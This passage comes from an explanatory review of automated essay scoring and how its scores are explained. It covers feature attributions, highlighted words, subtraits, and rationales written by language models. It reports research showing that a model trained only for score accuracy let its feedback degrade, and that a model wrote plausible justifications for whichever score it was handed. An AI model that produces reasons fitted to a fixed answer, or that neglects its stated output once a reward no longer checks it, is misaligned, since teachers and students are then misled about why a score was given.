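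Wisniewski and colleagues also sorted the feedback into rewards and punishments, plain correction, and high-information feedback. The effect depended substantially on how much information the feedback contained. This fits the earlier review, in which the largest effects came from telling students about a task and how to do it better, and smaller ones from praise, rewards and punishment. Feedback also had a larger effect on knowledge and skills than on motivation or behaviour. A score alone gives some information, but a scale from 0 to 6 allows only seven different messages.

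### Automated feedback and the quality of writing

*Automated feedback and writing* (Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer, 2023) found that individual automated feedback improved students' writing by 0.55 standard deviations on average. The average comes from 20 studies, selected from 4,462 records, with a total of 2,828 students in secondary and higher education. Each study compared students who got this feedback with students who got no feedback, feedback from a teacher or peer, or a more limited form of automated feedback.

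Other recent estimates are similar or much higher. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.59 for people writing in a second or foreign language, and another that found 0.86 for overall writing quality. Both used only scores from the end of each study, so a class that started ahead would have looked as if the software had helped it. Fleckenstein and colleagues' own estimate is more careful because they accounted for starting scores wherever they could. However, they included only studies from scholarly journals, and disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal.

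Results varied widely between studies, and nobody has established why. Fleckenstein and colleagues compared secondary with university students, first-language with second-language writers, and short with long periods of use, among other things. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 20 studies are too few to reveal any but large ones. Some studies measured success by the student's revision of the same text, and others by a new piece of writing. A student who accepts every correction will hand in a better revision whether or not they have learned anything.

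The average of 0.55 doesn't show how much a score helps without comments. To measure that, a study would have to compare students who see only a score with students who also get comments. Any such study would count as a comparison of fuller and more limited automated feedback, and the analysis groups those with comparisons to teacher and peer feedback. The 0.55 is therefore evidence for automated feedback in general, and a school that buys software that gives only trait scores can't assume its students will benefit as much.

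A small study from China suggests how students divide their attention between a score and comments. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Automated Essay Scoring System Reduce Motivation to Learn English Writing?*, surveyed 29 undergraduates who used Pigai, a widely used program for marking English essays. Pigai gives an overall score, four trait scores (vocabulary, sentences, text structure and theme) and comments on each sentence. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated their willingness to revise after seeing the advice at 0.63, the most positive answer in the survey. Their feelings on seeing the score averaged 0.17. They reported putting more effort into vocabulary (0.37) and sentences (0.45) than into structure (0.07) or theme (−0.07).

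Gui and colleagues think the students were using advanced words and complicated sentences to get higher scores. Pigai's feedback may also play a part. It marks spelling and grammar mistakes and suggests better words, so students have specific changes to make to their vocabulary and sentences, but they may have little more than the score to guide them on structure. The survey had no comparison group and relied on students' own reports, so it can't separate these explanations. The students wanted to know what went into their scores, and Gui and colleagues recommend that the program show them.

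### Why a reason may not be enough

Suppose the student with the patience essay gets the explanation as well as the 2. It might read: "The story goes straight from the start of the wait to the end of it, and nothing happens in between." This is a fairly good justification, because the student can see what the raters found weak and compare the essay with the standard. But the student still has to invent something that happens during the wait, decide how long it should take to tell, and make it lead to the calm ending.

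Butler and Nisan's comments were justifications of the same sort. "You wrote many short words, but not many long ones" identifies a weakness without explaining how to fix it. It worked because the remedy is obvious. Sadler observed that remedies become harder to infer from weaknesses as tasks become more complex and allow more kinds of good answer. A misspelled word has one correction, but a badly organized story could be revised in dozens of ways, some of which would make it worse. Changing one quality of a text also tends to disturb the others. Lengthening the middle of the patience essay, for example, could improve its organization but introduce new mistakes.

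The student may also not understand the reason. In Sadler's example, a teacher tells a student that a piece of work is not as coherent as it should be. Coherence means different things in a painting and an essay, and the student may not know which parts should fit together, or how. A student who does understand may still lack the skill to improve the work, since people can learn to recognize good work well before they can produce it. In a later commentary, Sadler wrote that nobody can simply assume students will know what to do with feedback.

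In *Is Written Feedback a Waste of Time?*, Hendrick describes research in which the type of feedback did not affect whether students tried to revise, but students who got more detailed feedback with specific examples were more likely to revise successfully. If this holds generally, a school would learn very little about how useful a machine's explanation was by counting how many students revised after seeing it.

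In 1989 Sadler thought it would be "difficult if not impossible" to get a computer to suggest remedies for work of this kind. Language models now suggest them for any essay in seconds, but Hattie and Timperley note that feedback on a particular task often fails to carry over to other tasks. A student who adds a conversation at the bus, as instructed, will have a better story about patience but may organize the next story just as badly.

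Sadler wanted students to judge their own work while writing it, without waiting for a teacher, which they learn by seeing how an experienced reader judges. A justification of why one essay got a 2 and another got a 5 would give them practice at this, even if it contained no advice. Sadler himself suggested having students assess one another's work, where they meet problems they have themselves and see how others solved them.

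### What a bare score is good for

The experiments suggest that scores can help when learners already know what to do. In Butler and Nisan's word task, grades worked nearly as well as comments and far better than no feedback. The pupils knew they had to find more and longer words, and the grade gave them a reason to try harder. The nearest equivalent in writing is probably proofreading, where a low score for Conventions could prompt a student who knows the rules to go back and check the spelling.

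Grades seem to motivate students who expect good ones, but the effect may last only as long as the grading does. In the middle session of Butler's 1988 experiment, when pupils expected another grade, high achievers who received grades averaged 25.0 on the word task, about the same as those who received comments. Three hours later, when they knew that nobody would grade the work, they averaged 16.5. Low achievers who received grades were already well behind in the middle session, averaging 12.5 compared with 17.9 for low achievers who received comments.

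A low score does not necessarily discourage students. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) combined 78 studies and found that negative feedback had no effect on people's interest in a task for its own sake, compared with neutral feedback or none. Expectations may matter more. *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust* (Conijn, Kahr and Snijders, 2023) found that students reacted strongly to the difference between a machine's grade and their own estimate. Ohio State University reports that, in a study by Koenka of a high-stakes test, grades with written comments motivated students more than no feedback did. This is some evidence against abolishing grades, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the grade rather than the comments.

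The strongest case for scores is that they let students follow their own progress. In Kluger and DeNisi's data, feedback that showed change since earlier attempts had about twice the average effect of feedback that did not. A program can score every draft within seconds, which no teacher could do. A student who sees Organization go from 2 to 4 after moving a paragraph has learned something about that revision from the scores alone.

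Students can use scores to track their progress only if the score rises when the writing improves. If a model gives marks in as narrow a range as the ones Kay and colleagues tested, a student could improve a great deal over a year and see almost no gain in score. Single trait scores were also less reliable than totals in that study, so a change of a point or two between drafts could easily be noise. A school that wants students to use scores this way should first check that the program gives clearly higher scores to revisions that teachers consider better.

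## Explaining a score by features, words and sentences

A feature attribution divides an essay's score among the measured features or words that influenced it. This is less simple for a neural network than for a weighted sum, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, extra length may raise the score of an essay with a varied vocabulary more than that of a repetitive one. The attribution therefore needs a rule for dividing these combined effects among the features.

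### Shapley values

The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. The players join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, each player's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining.

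For an essay score, the features take the place of the players. Suppose only two features matter, length (A) and variety of vocabulary (B), and a program gives an average essay a 3 and one student's essay a 5. With the student's real length and an average vocabulary, the program gives a 4. With the real vocabulary and an average length, it gives a 3.5.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
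| A, then B | 4 − 3 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| B, then A | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two credits add up to 2, which is the whole gap between the average essay and this one. With *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score the program gives when it has the essay's real values for only those features. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, this share is always one half. The second bracket is how much the score changes when *i* is added to S.

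A teacher can learn from these credits that length did more than vocabulary to raise this essay's score above the average. But the credits don't predict the effect of a revision. Cutting the essay to average length would lower the score by 1.5, to 3.5, rather than by the 1.25 credited to length, because half a point comes from having both features together and Shapley's rule splits it evenly between them. The credits also don't show whether length should count.

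In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method for applying this rule to machine learning. It expresses each score as a starting value, usually the average prediction, plus one credit per feature. In an example from Kumar and Boulanger's *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring* (2020), an average of 3.76 plus credits of −0.46, 0.10, −0.63, −0.54 and 0.23 gives a score of 2.46.

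The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. For the 282 features in Kumar and Boulanger's scorer, that number has 85 digits, so SHAP has to estimate the credits. The general-purpose version took about eight hours to explain the scores of 314 essays. Two versions designed for neural networks took a few seconds and were no less accurate. That speed makes it practical to explain a score while a student is still writing.

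### SHAP on stories about patience

Kumar and Boulanger used 1,567 Grade 7 stories from the same collection as the patience essay. Software measured 1,592 properties of each story, such as the variety of its words and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. They dropped properties that hardly varied or closely tracked another one, which left 282. They then trained neural networks to predict the Style score from these, keeping back 314 stories for testing. In a companion paper, *SHAPed automated essay scoring* (2020), Boulanger and Kumar applied SHAP to the organization trait.

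Length raised the predicted Style scores of long stories by up to 1.5 points and lowered those of short ones by up to 1 point. Part of the reduction for short stories came from a measure of vocabulary variety that needs at least 42 words and defaults to zero for anything shorter.

Other features affected scores in ways that conflict with good writing. Predicted scores rose with the number of sentence fragments, and a story with no fragments lost credit. Scores also rose as direct objects per clause fell, although the rubric asks for varied sentences. One student wrote a single garbled sentence about breaking a finger, which human raters gave a 1 for Style and the program gave a 3. The SHAP breakdown helped the researchers see that the grammar software had failed to recognize "my finger" as the object of "broke", and that the apparent lack of objects had raised the score. The software had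 also found no grammatical errors, apparently because the sentence was too broken for it to analyse.

The scorer was not very accurate. Its best version matched the human score exactly on 55% of the test stories, while always guessing the most common score would have matched 46%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its networks received only measured features. Most later scorers take the text itself, so there are no ready-made features for an explanation to attribute the score to.

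### Features for a scorer that takes raw text

One way around this is to build a second model that predicts the scorer's scores from measured features of the writing, and then explain that model. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used this method on nearly 13,000 responses to each of three writing prompts from grades 6 and 8. They first trained six scorers, one for each combination of prompt and trait (Expression or Conventions). The scorers used DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, and agreed well with human raters (QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89).

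Hemenway and Wolfe then measured 61 features of each response and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each scorer's output from those features. On responses kept back for testing, the forests reproduced 81–95% of the variation in the scorers' output. They also averaged the features into six groups, such as cohesion and grammar. A teacher would find six groups much easier to use than 61 features, but the groups reproduced only 33–57% of the variation, so an explanation based on them would have missed much of what the scorers did.

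When the researchers applied SHAP to the six forests, "cohesion strength" was the most important feature in every one. It combines the number of sentences with the overlap in words between neighbouring sentences. "Response completeness" also ranked high in all six. It only counts sentences and reaches its maximum at five, so the patience essay would count as fully complete.

The explanations for the two traits were hard to tell apart because they listed largely the same features in a different order. Of the 20 most important features for Expression, 15 to 18 were also among the top 20 for Conventions, depending on the prompt. Vocabulary mattered more for Expression, while clause length and readability mattered more for Conventions.

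Hemenway and Wolfe also checked how well the 15 leading features matched the rubrics. For Expression, 90–95% of their combined importance came from features related to the rubric. For Conventions, the share was only 12–18%, because features for cohesion and completeness still ranked near the top and those for grammar and mechanics did not. The scorers may have been judging spelling and punctuation partly by how well developed a response was. But the features for grammar and mechanics were crude, and one researcher decided which features matched which part of the rubric, so the study doesn't show whether the mismatch comes from the scorers or from the explanation.

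Another difficulty is that the features overlap. Several of the 61 were combinations of others, and when features carry the same information, the credit each one gets depends partly on what else is on the list. If a developer added another measure of length, the existing ones would probably get less credit, even though the scorer itself had not changed.

### Highlighted words

A program can also attribute the score to individual words in the essay and shade those that affected it most. One method, *integrated gradients*, starts from a blank text, moves toward the real one in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the score is to each word along the way. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) applies this method to two neural models that score the ASAP essays.

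*EXPATS* (Manabe and Hagiwara, 2021) describes a free toolkit that produces such displays. In tests on ASAP, misspelled words stood out in essays with low predicted scores, and uncommon words such as "predators" stood out in essays with high ones. A student can see what to fix when a misspelling is highlighted, but it is less clear what to conclude when "predators" is highlighted, except perhaps to use more uncommon words.

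In *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) compared a neural network's important words with the ones human graders pick out. They used short answers by Grade 10 students, typically 40 to 60 words long, so the results may not carry over to essays. Their scoring models used BERT, a language model that represents each word by drawing on the other words in the text, in proportions called attention weights. They treated the words with the most attention as the important ones. Researchers dispute whether attention measures importance, and Zeng and colleagues cite work on both sides.

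Twenty people with teaching experience each scored 30 answers and marked the words that raised or lowered the quality. The researchers compared these words with the network's using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.252, compared with 0.149 for words picked at random. If both lists had ten words, they would share about four, compared with two or three by chance.

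The agreement is real but modest. The study doesn't report how closely two human graders agree, so it isn't clear how much higher the agreement could go. It was almost as high (0.248) when only the grader or only the network had scored the answer correctly, so a teacher can't take sensible-looking highlights as a sign that the score is right.

Overlap was lower for words that graders thought had hurt an answer (0.174) than for words that had helped it (0.251). The graders themselves found weaknesses harder to mark, and they marked harmful words in about 43% of the answers, compared with about 75% for helpful words. One likely reason is that a weak answer often lacks something, and graders can't highlight missing words. The patience essay has the same problem, since its main weakness is that nothing happens during the wait.

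### Scores for single sentences

Sentences are a more natural unit than words for talking about writing. Shapley's rule works for sentences too, and the patience essay has only five, so a program could score all 32 sets of them. But a story with its second and fourth sentences missing is unlike anything a student would hand in, so the scorer's output for it may mean little.

In *Through the Sentence Lens*, Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) trained models to score sentences directly. They consider existing explanations either counterintuitive or too complex for classrooms. Human raters had scored only whole essays, so the researchers first derived an approximate score for each sentence by ablation, which means removing parts of a text and seeing what difference it makes. They tested the models on ASAP and on MEWS, a collection of English essays by secondary students in Germany and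 Switzerland, and compared the sentence scores with human judgments.

The finer detail made the essay score somewhat less accurate. For language quality, most of the sentence models did about as well as a model that scored the whole essay. For content, the approach worked better on prompts with shorter texts. This makes sense because a reader can judge the grammar of a sentence alone but often needs the rest of the essay to judge what it contributes. Organization would probably be even harder to score this way, since it depends on how the sentences fit together.

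Another option is to label sentences before scoring the essay. *ArguLens* (2026) describes open-source software for argumentative essays by US middle-school students. The software classifies each sentence by its role in the argument, calculates the score from features of the essay, and links its suggestions to the labels. A label gives the student a reason to look at a sentence, whereas a sentence score of 2 comes without a reason, just as a score for the whole essay does.

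### Subtraits

A program can also divide up the trait being scored, rather than the essay. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the education company Pearson. The researchers split the traits "Purpose and Organization" and "Evidence and Elaboration" into four subtraits each, and each subtrait has its own rubric from 0 to 3. For the introduction, a 0 means the student fails to introduce the topic, a 2 means the topic is clear, and a 3 requires an opening that catches the reader's interest.

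Four specialists in English teaching scored 225 informative texts by middle-school students, five from each of 45 prompts, giving each text two sets of scores. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the rubric for each subtrait and asked it for a score and the passages supporting that score. They ran it ten times on each text and gave it no scored examples. The table shows agreement measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

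| Subtrait | Two human scorers | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the topic | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Paragraph organization | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Cohesion and transitions | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Concluding statement | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Explanation of main points | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Facts and quotations | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Domain-specific vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Formal style | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The human scorers agreed better on each of the four organization subtraits than on Purpose and Organization as a whole (0.34). This is a good argument for scoring subtraits even when no machine is involved. Two teachers who disagree about a text's organization may still agree that it has no conclusion. But for Evidence and Elaboration, agreement on the whole trait (0.54) was about the same as on its parts.

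The researchers averaged the human scores for each trait's four subtraits and compared the average with the human trait score to see whether the subtraits account for the trait. The correlation was 0.718 for Purpose and Organization and 0.767 for Evidence and Elaboration. Squaring these figures shows that the subtraits account for a little over half of the variation in the trait scores. Some of the rest is probably noise, given how much the scorers disagreed, and some may reflect qualities that no subtrait covers.

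The model's scores were much weaker. They were fairly consistent from one run to the next, but the model rarely used the ends of the scale, much like the models Kay and colleagues tested on university essays. It gave a 0 to only 14% of the conclusions that humans had scored 0. Newer models may well do better, but they would need a new trial.

The passages the model selected to support its scores had a similar weakness. In one text that scored 0 because it had no conclusion, the human scorer selected nothing, but the model selected every paragraph. For transitions, a human selected single linking words, while the model selected the whole sentences containing them. A teacher who wanted to check the score would have to reread most of the text.

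Subtrait scores, like comments from a separate tool, don't show how another program produced a trait score. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues plan to use subtrait scores and the supporting passages to train a model that explains trait scores.

### The patience essay explained four ways

The table illustrates how each method might present the patience essay's 2 out of 6 for Organization. All the results in it are invented.

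| Method | What the teacher would see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average prediction 3.6; number of words −1.1; few linking words −0.6; repeated topic words +0.1; prediction 2.0 |
| Word highlighting | "patience" and "bus" shaded |
| Sentence scores | 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3 out of 6 |
| Subtraits, each out of 3 | introduction 2, paragraphs 1, cohesion 1, conclusion 2 |

The subtraits would be the easiest to check, because the teacher could compare each score with a few lines of rubric. The sentence scores would at least direct attention to the fourth sentence. The highlights would show little more than the story's topic. The student would not learn from any of the four that the wait itself is missing. Pearson's subtraits were made for informative writing. A set designed for stories could include one for how events develop, which would come much closer to identifying the problem.

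Of the four explanations, only the feature attribution shows the student precisely what lowered the score, but it is also the most likely to mislead the student.

### Accurate explanations that make bad advice

A common objection to feature lists is that they can accurately describe how the scorer works and still be useless, or even harmful, to a writer. Andrade-Lotero and colleagues argue along these lines that traditional language features stand in for writing skills but don't explain them. For example, a student who learns that a low word count lowered their score by 1.1 points could simply pad the story.

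Kumar and Boulanger's attempt to turn SHAP into feedback shows how this can happen. They took a short piece about patience at school with a Style score of 3, corrected some of the spelling and split its two sentences into four. The predicted score was then 3.47. In the SHAP results, repeated verbs in neighbouring sentences were among the main things lowering it, and they estimated that using different verbs would raise it to 3.65. They changed "use my patience" to "demonstrate my patience" and "are bushy" to "become bushy", and made several similar edits. The prediction rose to 3.98, enough for a 4. The gain was nearly three times the estimate, probably because the new verbs changed other features as well. Kumar and Boulanger present this as an improvement, but many teachers would prefer the plainer version.

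Length is harder to dismiss than repeated verbs, because human scores are related to it too. Kundu (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, found a strong correlation between the two in the ASAP essays. Students with more to say usually write more, and describing the wait would lengthen the patience essay, but so would padding. Error counts are safer as advice, since correcting a misspelling rarely makes an essay worse, but fixing every mistake in the patience essay would still leave a story in which nothing happens.

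For anyone checking the scorer, the perverse items are the most valuable part of the list. Nobody would have guessed from the agreement figures that Kumar and Boulanger's scorer gave credit for sentence fragments. A developer who sees this can repair the model, and a teacher who sees that a student lost a point because of length can decide to ignore that part of the score. So the objection is a good reason not to give students the list as advice, but the list is still worth producing for developers and teachers.

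Developers could avoid the problem by building scorers from features that people already recognize. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2026) built such a system, AnalyticScore, and found that the features it identified in responses matched well with those identified by human annotators. Explanations that use such features are more likely to help students, provided the scorer also weights them sensibly.

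An easier solution would be to keep the existing scorer and show students only the features that belong to the rubric. For Hemenway and Wolfe's Conventions scorers, the omitted features would account for more than four-fifths of the leading features' total importance. Students would get more sensible advice about grammar and punctuation, but a misleading idea of what determined their scores.

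## Explaining a score with a written rationale

A rationale explains a score in ordinary sentences. Unlike a list of features or highlighted words, it can point to something missing from an essay, such as any account of the wait in the patience essay. Language models write rationales easily, but in 2025 the large models that gave good reasons scored essays poorly, and the small models that scored well produced only numbers. Do and colleagues built RaDME (Rationale-Driven Multi-trait automated Essay scoring) to get both good scores and good reasons from one small model.

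### How RaDME works

RaDME relies on distillation, in which a large model produces examples and a smaller one learns to imitate them. Do and colleagues first gave Llama 3.1-70B the writing task, the essay and the human trait scores with their ranges, and asked it to explain each of these scores in one sentence. The prompt ended with the start of the first answer, "1) Style score 3:", which was enough to get the same format for every trait. The prompt did not include the rubric, so the model had to guess what a 2 out of 6 means from the number and the range.

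The researchers then used these sentences to train T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, compared with the large model's 70 billion. Each training example covers one trait of one essay. The input is the essay and an instruction naming the trait and the writing prompt. The output is the trait, the human score and the large model's rationale, in that order. After training, the small model predicts the score without the large one.

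The paper gives the generation formula as

P(t, ŝ, r̂ | E, t, p) = ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, E, t, p)

where *E* is the essay, *t* the trait, *p* the number of the writing prompt, ŝ the predicted score and r̂ the predicted rationale. The *y*s are the words, or parts of words, that make up the output, and the product runs over all of them. The probability of each one depends on the essay and on everything the model has already written. For Organization, the model writes the trait's name, then a score, then the first word of the rationale. The rationale can therefore depend on the score, but the score is fixed before the rationale exists. Oddly, the instruction still tells the model to assign the score "based on the generated rationale".

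Do and colleagues also had the model produce the scores and rationales for all traits in a single output. On the one portion of the data they tested, average agreement with human scores (QWK) was only 0.454. They suggest that the model loses information about the essay as the text it generates gets longer.

### Rationales for the patience essay

The table paraphrases what the large model wrote about the patience essay when it had the human scores.

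| Trait | Human score | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 3 out of 6 | Simple sentences and basic words, with little variety |
| Conventions | 4 out of 6 | Some control of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but noticeable errors such as "Being patience" and "Me and my group" |
| Organization | 2 out of 6 | An abrupt jump from the difficulty of being patient to a particular memory, and no clear conclusion or link back to the opening |
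| Content | 2 out of 6 | A brief, superficial anecdote that doesn't develop the idea of patience or explore why the experience mattered |
| Overall | 11 out of 30 | Some basic skills, but weak organization, content and style |

The reasons for Conventions are the most useful because both errors are in the essay, so a teacher can check them in seconds and the student can correct them. The reasons for Organization are less reliable. The essay does jump, but its last sentence, about being calm and patient until the others came, does link back to the opening. No rationale mentions that nothing happens during the wait, although the one for Content comes close.

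The model also wrote fluent explanations of two scores without mentioning how they were produced, because it had only the numbers. The 3 for Style comes from two raters who disagreed, and the overall score of 11 leaves out the doubling of points for ideas. A truthful explanation would have to include these facts. The model's sentence about the overall score is general enough to fit a 9 or a 13 equally well.

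Do and colleagues also gave the model the same essay without the human scores. It then gave Organization a 3 and wrote that the writer tried to tell a story with a clear beginning and end. When it had to justify the human score of 2, it wrote that the essay had no clear conclusion. A teacher who saw only one of these explanations would probably find it plausible.

### What rationales add to accuracy

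Rationales can also help a model to score. *Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RMTS, that uses rationales as input. In a separate request for each trait, a language model receives the essay and that trait's rubric and writes an assessment. A smaller model, trained on human scores, then takes the essay and all the assessments and returns only scores.

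The table compares these systems by their average QWK across the ASAP traits, as Do and colleagues report it. ArTS, which Do developed earlier with other colleagues, writes all the trait scores one after another, without reasons.

| System | Output | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| RaDME | Score, then rationale | 0.711 |
| RaDME with the order reversed | Rationale, then score | 0.682 |
| RaDME trained without rationales | Score | 0.664 |
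| Llama 3.1-70B without human scores | Score, then rationale | 0.401 |
| RMTS with rationales from GPT-3.5 | Scores | 0.708 |
| ArTS | Scores | 0.700 |

Training on rationales raised RaDME's average by 0.047, but the version without rationales is a weak comparison because it scores each trait separately and can't use one trait's score to help predict the next. ArTS can use earlier trait scores, and with the same T5-large model its average came within 0.011 of RaDME's. It is safer to conclude that RaDME gives reasons without losing accuracy. This is still an achievement, since most earlier systems that produced scores and feedback together scored essays poorly.

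RMTS is about as accurate as RaDME, and a developer could show its assessments to teachers. But the assessments and the scores come from different models, so a student could get a 4 with an assessment that describes a 2. RMTS also needs the larger language model for every new essay.

Chu and colleagues checked how much information the assessments contain by training models on them without the essays. Most of these models reached more than 80% of the QWK they had reached with the essays alone, although one reached only 40–50%. When the researchers removed the Organization assessments from one model's input, its performance hardly changed, so a scorer can evidently receive a rationale and make little use of it.

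### The order of score and rationale

RaDME scored every trait less accurately when it wrote the rationale before the score, and the largest drop was for Voice, from 0.623 to 0.524. Do and colleagues argue that choosing the score first gives the explanation something definite to justify. That could explain why the rationales are better in that order, but it doesn't explain why the scores are more accurate.

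Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, offer a better explanation of the scores. They trained three small models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, using rationales from a larger model. One of the three, GPT-2, had these results on one set of questions:

| Training examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% |
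| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% |
| Answer, then rationale with its words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Rationale with its words shuffled, then answer | 34.6% |

Training the small model on rationales helped even when it gave its answer before the rationale, so reasoning can't have produced the gain in that case. Shuffling the words in the rationales hardly reduced the gain, and a few key words from each were enough to get all of it. The rationale seems to work as an extra hint during training about what connects the question to the answer. When the rationale comes first, the model also has to learn to write a coherent one, and a bad rationale can make the answer worse.

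If this also holds for essays, RaDME might have gained almost as much accuracy from scrambled rationales, so its higher QWK is not evidence that its reasons are good. Do and colleagues report no test with scrambled rationales.

Large models that work from instructions, without special training, seem to score more accurately when they reason first. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026), models rated questions meant for use before a lesson, and their ratings were closer to human ones when they were asked to write an analysis based on the rubric first. But for one poorly defined criterion, this helped little until the researchers revised the rubric. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also links more reasoning to more accurate judgments of whether a student has met a criterion. Neither experiment used essays.

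Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, found that a small model can also write its reasons before its scores without losing accuracy. In their system, HiFTS, Gemini 3 received the essays, the rubric and the human scores, and wrote feedback on each essay as a whole and then on single traits. A model with about 4 billion parameters learned to write such feedback, followed by the scores. The researchers improved it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several outputs and training favoured those with scores close to the human ones and, to a lesser extent, feedback similar to Gemini's.

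The finished system averaged 0.711 on the ASAP traits, the same as RaDME. Imitation alone had brought it to 0.685, close to the 0.682 of RaDME with the order reversed. Part of the later gain came from an extra step. A separate small scorer estimates the essay's overall quality, and this estimate is added to the instructions, so even in this design a rough score comes before the reasons. Yang and colleagues measured the step's effect in a version built on an older model. Reinforcement learning raised that version's average from 0.674 to 0.685, and adding the estimate raised it further to 0.704.

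### Who judged the rationales

Do and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 1,000 pairs of rationales, one from the small model and one from the large model. It rated the small model's rationale at least as accurate as the large model's in 66.7% of cases, and at least as relevant in 62.5%. "Relevant" meant that the rationale included the necessary information. GPT-4o rated both rationales as poor in about 9% of cases. A GPT-4 evaluation of 100 rationales also favoured writing the score first, on coherence, accuracy, completeness and specificity.

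These results show that the small model learned to imitate the large one fairly well. It is harder to tell whether a teacher would accept the reasons. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer judge, GPT-5.5, on 136 pairs of feedback for which two people had agreed on a preference. GPT-5.5 matched their choice in 78.7% of pairs when simply asked to compare the two pieces, and in 91.9% when given a detailed checklist of yes-or-no questions about the feedback. Do and colleagues used the simple comparison, so GPT-4o may well have made the wrong choice in a fifth of the pairs or more.

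The examples in their paper also contain mistakes. An essay about airships had a 2 for Language. Both models correctly identified "costed" as an error, but the large model also listed "if the shell broke, the dirigible could hurt many people" as a grammatical error, and the small model listed "hit something or caught fire". Neither phrase contains an error, and a student who tried to correct them would waste time or make the essay worse.

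No teacher or student took part in any of these evaluations. Do and colleagues open their paper by claiming that scores without reasons leave instructors and learners unconvinced, but they did not test this claim or whether RaDME's rationales were any more convincing. They acknowledge that the effect on people remains to be studied. Newer work has the same gap. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare versions of their feedback, and *PsyScore* (2026), which describes a system with a separate scorer and feedback generator, relies partly on simulated student revisions.

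### Better scores with worse reasons

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accurate scores don't guarantee good reasons. Their system, RLAES, uses a language model with about 9 billion parameters to write feedback on an essay and then give an overall score. They trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded only accurate scores. For a second version, they also rewarded good feedback, which another language model judged against the checklist.

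| Version | QWK, overall score | Share of checklist met |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.618 |
| Rewarded for scores only | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| Rewarded for scores and feedback | 0.803 | 0.679 |

The two trained versions scored equally well, but the one rewarded only for its scores wrote much worse feedback than the model did before training. On the first writing prompt, its feedback improved slightly at the start of training and then collapsed while its scoring kept improving. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first used the feedback to work out the score and later learned to predict the score directly from the essay, after which nothing in the training kept the feedback useful.

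The two human judges, both engineers, preferred the second version's feedback to the first's in 96% of 240 pairs. Teachers might have weighed the feedback differently, but a gap that large would be hard to reverse.

### AERA Chat

Some tools let teachers check the rationales. *AERA Chat* (Li, Bobrov and colleagues, 2024) describes one for short answers in science and biology, made with the UK exam board AQA. A teacher enters the question, the key points of a correct answer and the marking rubric, then uploads a batch of answers. Several models each return a score and a rationale, which the teacher can view side by side. The teacher can also ask follow-up questions, choose the better rationale or write a new one.

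Colours link the key points in the rubric to the matching parts of the answer, and mark which parts of a rationale give reasons for awarding or taking off points. GPT-4o adds these colours afterwards. They help with reading, but unlike the highlights from integrated gradients, they don't measure what influenced the score.

Li and colleagues tested the tool with two general OpenAI models and with AERA, a smaller model they had trained on answers to the same questions. AERA scored the answers far better, with a QWK of 0.73 to 0.82 on the four questions, compared with 0.01 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Human annotators then checked the rationales for 20 answers and rejected any that contained a mistake. They accepted 40% of AERA's, 40% of GPT-4o's and 45% of those from the older ChatGPT model. Twenty answers are too few to rank the models, but AERA's large lead in scoring didn't extend to its rationales.

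Newer general models can score some short answers very well. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), GPT-5 reached a QWK of 0.951 on school mathematics. Mathematics answers are usually easier to check against a marking scheme than essays, so GPT-5 may not score organization or style as accurately.

### Asking for reasons criterion by criterion

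A simpler approach is to give a general model better instructions, without training it. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) instructs GPT-4.1 to assess an essay one trait at a time. For each trait, the model must first quote or paraphrase the part of the essay that supports its judgment, then choose a label from a fixed list. A teacher can check a quotation faster than a general remark about "weak structure".

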